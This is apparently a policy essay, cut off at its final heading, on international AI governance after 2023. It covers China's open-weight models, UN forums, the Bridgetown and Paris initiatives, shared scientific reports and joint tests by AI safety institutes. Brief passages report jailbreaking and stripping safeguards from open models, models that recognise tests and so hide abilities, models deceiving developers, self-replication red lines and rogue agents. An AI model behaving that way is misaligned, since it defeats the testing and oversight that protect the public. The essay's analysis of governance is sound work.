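Critics mainly object that a developer can't take back an open model once it is published. If a closed model turns out to help with cyberattacks, its developer can change it, block the attackers or switch it off. But copies of an open model keep working on other people's computers, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards with further training. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier than comparable Western ones to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards.

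Open models are both attractive and dangerous because nobody can recall them once they are published. Washington can't withdraw one from a foreign ministry, as it withdrew Anthropic's model in June, but nobody can take one away from a criminal group either. To set a norm on open weights, governments would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish, and they have no agreed way of measuring those abilities.

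One response is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model before publishing it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot gave up some ability for safety, which is more than critics of Chinese laboratories might expect. But the model whose weights it published was still far better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored 33 percent.

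Openness also has commercial and political purposes. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants open models to become the world's default and take customers and pricing power from American companies. Fudan University expects Chinese software tools and cloud services to spread with the models. Schaefer describes a chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. Users who can keep a copy of a Chinese model depend less on China than subscribers to a closed American model depend on the United States, but they will still need Chinese developers for the next version.

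García Herrero also doubts that the companies can afford to release open models, because a developer can't charge much for a model anyone may copy. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). If other companies do the same, China will have trouble presenting open models as a lasting public good.

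Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, cites media reports in a DigiChina piece that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. She can't tell whether the motive would be safety or fear of losing know-how. Either way, China would be limiting access to technology on grounds of its own security, which is what it accuses Washington of doing.

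### How far rules at home match the diplomacy

China's domestic rules are consistent with its diplomacy on sovereignty. Beijing applies its political content rules to foreign companies too, and accepts that other governments may set their own rules. China is less consistent on equality and cultural diversity. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model from local data and traditional Chinese characters to depend less on Chinese models. Xi said AI should not erode the uniqueness of different countries' cultures, but Costigan doubts that Beijing, which regards Taiwan as part of China, would support the project.

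The gap between what China calls for and what it requires is largest for frontier models. In Shanghai, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", but China's official risk framework, which covers that danger, is voluntary. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that China still regulates applications more than the underlying models, on which it imposes "modest requirements".

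The Chinese government could probably demand more of its AI developers. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a comparison with the United States, finds that Beijing does more than Washington to coordinate the companies and agencies involved in AI. The government already makes developers test their models with hundreds of political questions, and it could also make them test whether the models help people build biological weapons. It may have held back because it did not want to slow its companies, or because their models seemed too weak to be dangerous.

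Lu favours the second explanation. She writes that officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, leaders have begun to speak about it more prominently. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, since China also gains customers and standing by showing that it shares other countries' fears.

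Arcesati finds the evidence for deeper concern mixed. In his speech, Xi made his first known public reference to loss of control over AI in particular, and he distinguished risks inherent in the technology from risks that come from its use. Both suggest worry about how models behave. But an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power. An official who shares that view might worry more about citizens relying on machines than about a model deceiving its developers.

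The speech is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do if safety required sacrifices. Schaefer expects stricter rules on what companies may release and more testing before release. Binding tests for loss of control would be much stronger evidence, especially if regulators held back a leading Chinese model that failed them while American competitors went ahead.

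## Whether all states or a few should make the rules

China's demand for an equal voice raises a question for every government: who should write the rules for frontier AI? All states could write them together, most likely through the UN, or a small group could write them and invite the rest to follow. Governments have tried both since 2023, so the arguments for each approach can be compared with what happened.

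### Fairness, compliance and speed

The case for universal membership rests partly on fairness. If someone can use a foreign model to attack a country's hospitals, that country should have a say in how the developer tests the model. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. The fairness argument is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle how much say each country should get. In the General Assembly, India and Barbados have one vote each, although India has about 5,000 times as many people.

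Wide membership could also improve the rules. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to a brief from the UN's scientific panel described in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Testers in California are unlikely to find those failures by themselves.

Supporters also argue that states won't keep a rule they had no part in writing. India's refusal to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this some support. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, which India considers discriminatory. But nearly every other state accepted the same terms, so states often join even when they resent the rules.

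Most governments could not exceed a limit on training frontier AI models even if they tried, so compliance depends on those who could. But a developer could move its work to a country outside the agreement, much as Chinese laboratories have used foreign data centres to use Nvidia chips. The limit would therefore need the cooperation of every country that can host a large data centre, which is many more countries than build frontier models but far fewer than the 193 members of the United Nations.

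Supporters of small groups reply that only a few states have frontier developers, and that large bodies weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, considers binding global frameworks unachievable in the present political climate. He expects "national frameworks applied globally" instead, along with company policies that apply to users wherever they live. Barbados would then be subject to rules made in Washington, Brussels or a company's offices, which supporters of universal membership want to prevent.

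### What the General Assembly has agreed

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States led the March resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China co-sponsored it. In July China led a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. The two rivals gave up little by supporting each other's resolutions, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and neither one limits what a developer may release.

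The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Its plans for AI drew on an advisory body that Guterres had convened in 2023, which recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. The process took less than three years, about as long as one ISO standard takes, but it produced a forum for discussion rather than a standard.

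### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

UN members gave the Dialogue a mandate to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" (Digital Watch, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*), but not to negotiate rules. They also tied the Dialogue's work to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides.

More than 3,000 people came to the first session, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All UN members could have attended, but about 30 sent no delegation. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries, about two-thirds, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This is the best evidence that a universal forum reaches governments that smaller forums miss.

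The General Assembly's president chose the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes this as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, safety, human rights and the divide between countries. It also included a separate segment, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", on how the many existing forums fit together.

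Guterres proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The Dialogue had no power to adopt these proposals.

The UN Global Dialogue's outcome was a summary that the co-chairs wrote themselves, so no government had to sign it. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of these were that countries need capacity and not just access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. CADE's list of recurring themes adds human rights, children and international cooperation. Few governments would object to any of these, and none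 sets a rule for frontier developers.

Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met later in July disagreed about how much the session had achieved. Some saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract. One speaker thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. According to the United Nations, the panel's next annual report will inform the second session, in May 2027.

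### Guterres's framework and the Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked for more than coordination. The organisers expected about 150 participants, some of them online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers excluded military AI and planned no negotiated text. In September, 135 leaders had raised AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017.

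At the close, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Countries without the means to apply it would get support. He urged states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

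Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. That should make it easier to accept, but it is hard to reconcile with independent oversight. An overseer without legal powers could test a model only if the developer agreed, and could publish its findings but not stop the release.

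In September, Guterres had said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A voluntary framework could fail for the same reasons. He seems to recognise this, because the day after Bridgetown he asked the Security Council for common methods to verify risks, and for companies to be held accountable as they are in aviation and medicine (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

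The timetable is also tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to take up the plan. The Dialogue meets about six months before the deadline but can't negotiate, so states would need a separate process. They could probably agree on a general framework in a year, since they adopted two AI resolutions in 2024. They are much less likely to agree on who may inspect an American or Chinese model.

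The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, lenders and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips so that each has at least basic computing power. Gill said that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

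Mottley made the most specific demand. allAfrica reports that she agreed a laboratory should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would help if an agent inside a Barbadian ministry began deleting records. It would not stop an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from a server in Virginia. Mottley would then have to rely on compensation, which requires a court that can enforce its judgment against a foreign company. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse her terms and lose very little. Developers would find the same clause much harder to refuse if thirty governments put it in their contracts.

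### Who signed at the four summits

The summits that began at Bletchley were meant to be a faster alternative to the UN. The host chose the guests, at least at first. The 28 countries at Bletchley agreed on which dangers from frontier AI worried them most, but not on what developers should do about them.

In a statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to propose thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. The statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds.

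Participants from more than 100 countries came to the Paris summit, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and the summit's statement covered only civilian AI. About 60 governments and organisations signed it, including China. Britain refused because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The United States did not sign either, and the closest it came to explaining why was Vice President Vance's speech at the summit, which warned about "excessive regulation". The two governments therefore wanted opposite changes, and a stricter text that satisfied Britain might have made the United States even less willing to sign.

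The United States returned as a signatory at India's summit in February 2026. The declaration had 86 signatories, including China, but it relied on voluntary initiatives, and critics called it too generic to protect the public, according to *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, an AFP report in The Daily Tribune. Michael Kratsios rejected global AI governance at the same summit. The American signature is therefore weak evidence that Washington had moved closer to the other governments.

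### The G7 at Évian

Seven rich democracies should find it easier to agree than 86 countries. At the Évian summit in June 2026, their leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure over a working lunch with technology executives, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. France also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the summit's discussions as partner countries.

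The clearest results on AI concerned children. G7 leaders wanted companies to build in safety from the design stage and to adapt a chatbot's language to the user's age. They also discussed sharing information on AI incidents, but did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts. A small group can evidently be specific when the harm is familiar and its members already agree. On frontier models, the G7 faced the same American objections as the UN, and China did not take part.

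### Moving ahead without Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It initially had backing from 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the text on the Finnish president's website, and from 32 countries by 20 November. Neither the United States nor China was an initial signatory. The leaders called for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. Although only a small group of states backed the call, it also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

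President Emmanuel Macron then hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has several commitments from developers and governments:

- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support tests by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
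- They will build ways to shut down the models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Governments also recognised a need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. This is close to what Mottley demanded, but it does not include a promise to pay.

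The first six countries to sign the Paris Call were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. A Dutch government list the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

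CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and the wording supports that complaint. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company argue that a particular test was not appropriate. Companies also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise, but this means little in a country whose authorities have set none. The shutdown promise covers only models within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

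Still, under the Paris Call, three of the most important American companies accepted commitments alongside foreign governments while their own government stayed out, which had not happened with the earlier summits' declarations by states. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. If the signatory countries required this, Google and Meta would have a reason to join that doesn't depend on the US government.

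### A text that both rivals could accept

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members, including the United States and China, and works by consensus. On 19 November 2026, its leaders adopted the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026) in Shenzhen, alongside their main declaration. The title includes employment and prosperity as aims, but not safety. Those aims suited both Trump, who opposed global AI rules at the same summit, and Xi, who presents access to AI as a right.

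The table puts this statement beside the others. It suggests that the number of countries does not explain how vague a text is.

| Text | Backing | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| UN resolutions, March and July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Yes | Yes | General principles; capacity-building |
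| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | A plan to propose risk thresholds |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives |
| Norway-Finland call, September 2026 | 20 countries at first, later 32, and the European Commission | Not initially | Not initially | Mandatory testing; a possible new institution |
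| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries at first, later 18 | No | No | Disclosure, outside tests and shutdown |
| APEC, November 2026 | 21 members | Yes | Yes | Employment and prosperity |

The United States and China both accepted texts in groups of 21, 28, 86 and 193 members, but none of those texts specifies what a developer must do before releasing a model. The most demanding texts come from mid-sized groups that neither country joined. Which countries take part therefore seems to matter more than how many do, since no agreement that includes both the United States and China has so far set detailed duties for developers. The sample is small, and American policy changed completely in January 2025, so this pattern could change with the next president.

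### What other states ask for

At the UN in September 2025, the top official of India's electronics ministry called for meaningful participation by the Global South, according to Informatics' *India Highlights Inclusive Approach to AI Governance at UN Headquarters*, an Indian government account. India's minister of state, Kirti Vardhan Singh, also said in Geneva that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse (The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*). India has not joined China's new organisation and was not an initial signatory of the Norway-Finland call.

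Brazil signed the Shanghai agreement. At the New Delhi summit, it was among the countries that warned of digital domination and asked for robust governance, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance*.

Kenyan President William Ruto and South African President Cyril Ramaphosa both signed the Norway-Finland call, which includes a demand for mandatory testing. Kenya's position therefore doesn't fit the idea that poorer countries put capacity ahead of safety. The signatories also ask for every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and for governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI. Kenya may see safety and capacity as parts of the same bargain.

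Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked in Geneva for financing and measurable progress on promises states have already made (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

A small group of states could meet some of these demands without giving other countries a vote, by paying for computing power, publishing its test results and accepting liability for damage abroad. But Brazil and India would have no say in which risks count as severe unless the group let them join.

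### Whether many forums help or harm

Having many overlapping forums lets governments experiment and turn to another forum when one is stuck. There is some evidence of both benefits. The company frameworks that began at Seoul later influenced laws in Europe and California. The Paris Call cites earlier efforts as groundwork, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting and the Norway-Finland call. American companies could still sign it when their government would not.

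The danger is that states will choose whichever forum demands least. The United States seems to have done this when it accepted the New Delhi and APEC texts and its own pro-growth statement but stayed out of the Paris Call, and China seems to have done so when it founded an organisation that cannot inspect anyone. But the United States also refused the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, before Pax Silica or the Shanghai organisation existed, so it did not need a weaker alternative in order to refuse. None of these forums has set binding limits on frontier models that a state could escape by joining another. If one ever does, the danger will become much more serious.

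Overlapping initiatives already burden small governments. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, signed the Shanghai agreement and backed the Norway-Finland call. It also has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 leaders and executives that the ITU helped launch in July. A ministry with two AI specialists could not follow all four. New forums can also leave people out. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, and others protested that the commission had no members from civil society, although such groups are often the first to hear from people whom AI has harmed.

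Camelli and de Mooij argue that fragmentation raises compliance costs, creates loopholes and erodes trust. They propose a single UN roadmap with annexes, and say that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only once states had brought scattered efforts together. However, global emissions kept rising after almost every state joined the 1992 climate convention, and the United States stayed out of the 2018 migration compact.

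The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better model for growing from a small group to a universal one. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders and later created a fund to help poorer countries replace them. For AI, Macron's condition for market access could work like the trade restrictions, and Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building could work like the fund. But the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, was in the protocol from the start. A Paris Call without the two countries that host most frontier AI developers would have to put pressure on those developers from outside.

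Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, along with the European Union and the African Union, so it brings together the main AI developers and several of the states asking for a say in the rules. It works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a demanding text.

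## Sharing evidence and test methods between governments

Governments that can't agree on rules for frontier AI can still share what they know about it. They can exchange scientific assessments, which summarise research on AI's capabilities and risks. They can also exchange test methods (the questions, software and scoring rules for an evaluation) and the results of testing particular models.

| What governments exchange | Example | What a rival could learn |
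|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | A yearly report on AI risks | Which dangers a country's experts take seriously, but few secrets, because most of the evidence is already public |
| Test method | A set of hacking challenges with scoring rules | How to get the best performance out of a model, and what to train a model to do |
| Test result | An unreleased model's score on those challenges | How far ahead the developer is, and where its safeguards fail |

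Test results are usually the most sensitive to share, since learning that a race is close can lead both sides to skimp on safety. Results for an open-weight model are an exception, because a rival can download the model and run the test itself. Some test methods are harmless to share and others are secret, depending on what they test.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), came out in February. More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups and an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, each panel member is nominated by one of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD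 or the European Union.

The advisory panel can comment on the report but has no veto. The writers decide what it contains, and Bengio has final responsibility for it. A government can therefore nominate an adviser without agreeing to the findings. The report also makes no policy recommendations.

The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier, and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the first edition included. Its main findings, from evidence published before December 2025, include these:

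- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.
- In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such abilities.
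- Models had become more likely to recognise when they were in a test, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.
- Models could not yet escape human control for good, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

Findings about what AI systems can do go out of date quickly. The UN's scientific panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems would be able to complete tasks roughly three to eight times as long a year after the evidence for a report was collected. For this reason, Yoshua Bengio's team published two short updates between the first and second editions of the International AI Safety Report.

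China nominated an adviser for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, but the United States declined to back the report. The US Commerce Department had been named on the 2025 edition. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said that American officials commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but would not sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or wanted less involvement in international projects.

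The refusal to back the report did little harm to its science. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The political loss may be greater, because if the American and Chinese governments had both backed the report, their negotiators could have started from its findings without first arguing about whether the risks exist.

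### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly wanted an assessment with a wider membership and subject. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40 experts from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. They serve as individuals and do not represent their governments.

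The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

The preliminary report covers jobs, health, children, human rights and the environment as well as security. The wider membership matters because a report limited to frontier risks would probably leave out dangers such as mistranslation. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that could kill a patient.

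The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. It concluded that evaluators should examine the whole system people use, including its tools and surroundings, not just the model. The panel can examine how a criminal might use a model to make a pathogen, but not how an army might, because its mandate excludes military AI.

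The co-chairs' decision to make no recommendations allows governments with opposing policies to accept the same evidence. However, a small ministry learns that it lacks evaluators, computing power and data, but not which it should pay for first. The panel does come close to a recommendation in its report, where it calls regular dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical" and describes a UN platform for it as "one promising option".

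In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. They found no public declarations of members' interests. They object that the report presents a "broad consensus" although the panel's mandate is to document disagreements too, and that it relies on evidence from AI developers and groups close to them while warning about developers who assess themselves. They say none of this proves that anyone has captured the panel.

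The United Nations has answered part of this criticism. It says in its FAQ that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the disclosures aren't public, so outsiders can't check them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing them for each member, as the European Medicines Agency does, and setting up a committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest.

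While negotiating the creation of the UN's AI panel, governments disagreed about how independent it should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, and richer countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes the text harder for them to disown later but also lets them weaken it. Governments don't approve the AI panel's findings this way, so they can't weaken the text during approval, but none has committed itself to the findings either.

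Agreement between the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two are not separate investigations. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, two of the panel's members also advised the safety report, and the panel cites that report as a source. Experts at the July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw growing agreement among international forums on AI risks, and attributed it partly to the panel's report and the safety report. The two reports' agreement may still help diplomats.

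A third assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), had two Chinese leaders and one from the University of Cambridge. Its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba, the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI. They used public information and 22 indicators to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier risks. Most countries had set up institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for controlling what deployed systems are permitted to do. The report also recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the results, which is close to what Western institutes have been trying to do.

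### Joint tests by the network of institutes

The network of AI safety institutes works mostly on methods. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). China Focus presents the removal of "safety" from the name as part of Washington's turn away from AI governance. The new name also fits the network's earlier joint exercises, which were mainly about how to measure.

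| Exercise | Models | Tasks | What it showed about comparing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model, could change the scores |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards | Safeguards varied by language, and automatic grading was not equally reliable everywhere |
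| July 2025 | Open and closed models working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Testing of agents was so new that the institutes studied the methods more than the scores |

For the first exercise, the institutes used two existing evaluation platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Testers used the same published model but still had to explain differences in their scores. If two governments exchanged only the final scores, they could easily mistake a difference in settings for a difference between models.

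The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some questions needed adapting as well as translating. For example, a question about stealing an American social security number means little in Kenya unless it is rewritten to refer to a Kenyan document. The institutes had both people and an AI model grade the answers, and concluded that human graders needed clearer instructions and that testers should check automatic graders more thoroughly. Otherwise, a model could appear safer in one language only because its grader was more lenient.

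The American and British institutes went further in December 2024, when they reported on joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45 percent of the 40 public hacking challenges that the American institute used, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. On part of the British institute's own set, o1 did worse than the best earlier model. Both results can be right, because the challenges were different. But a third government that saw only one of them would have misjudged whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models.

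These tests required a lot of trust. OpenAI had to let two governments examine a product it had not yet sold, and each government had to let the other see what its testers could do. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised, experts suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should show only to institutions and evaluators. Allies can arrange such restricted access fairly easily, but American companies would be very unlikely to give it to a Chinese institute.

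### China's institute and the network

China had no equivalent institute when the network first met in November 2024. Chinese research bodies launched one in February 2025, called the China AI Safety and Development Association (China Focus calls it the China AI Development and Safety Research Network). Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also includes two bodies with direct ties to the government, the China Center for Information Industry Development and CAICT, the academy that promotes Chinese evaluation standards at the ITU.

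A Carnegie Endowment study cited by China Focus describes the Chinese body as a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute. This makes cooperation harder because a foreign institute has to work out which member would run a test and who could promise to keep the test questions secret. China Focus adds that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or the state's. This uncertainty matters for joint research papers, but it is a weak reason to keep China out of the network, because every member there represents a government.

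The American centre's remit is probably a bigger obstacle to a Chinese institute joining. The centre's staff examine Chinese models for backdoors and foreign influence, so the institute would be sharing methods with people who investigate Chinese companies. China has meanwhile begun a separate effort to pool evaluation resources through CAICT's initiative. An institute in Singapore or Kenya could take part in both efforts and share methods between them.

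### Unofficial talks between experts

Scientists have met across this divide more often than officials have. The US-based Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries. China Focus counts five meetings since October 2023, in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants in Beijing agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including self-replication without human approval and help with weapons. Participants in Shanghai, who included Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, discussed AI models that deceive people.

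The Singapore Consensus came from a wider conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025. It has 88 signatories from 11 countries and sets research priorities for building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. Researchers can support such a list without approving any law or revealing anything about a model, which helps explain why people from rival countries signed it.

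The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since October 2019. They have also published a glossary with American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. The glossary is useful because one Chinese word covers both safety and security, and because officials mean different things by "human control". On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI and to discuss international coordination.

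China Focus argues that these contacts survived because they did not depend on political support. Private foundations paid for the Brookings and Tsinghua talks, so neither government could end them by cutting a budget. By contrast, American cooperation with China on climate change relied on senior politicians and shrank when Trump first took office. But because the talks are independent, officials do not have to act on them, and China Focus acknowledges that no process brings the glossary's definitions into NIST's work.

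The essay also expressed doubt that the two governments would set up a framework for AI cooperation under the current administration, but they agreed on an official dialogue in September 2026. It is hard to say whether the unofficial meetings helped bring this about, because trade interests and a series of alarming incidents could explain the agreement on their own. The meetings' influence would be easier to see if the official dialogue adopted the glossary's terms or one of the research priorities from Singapore.

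### Which areas are safest for rivals

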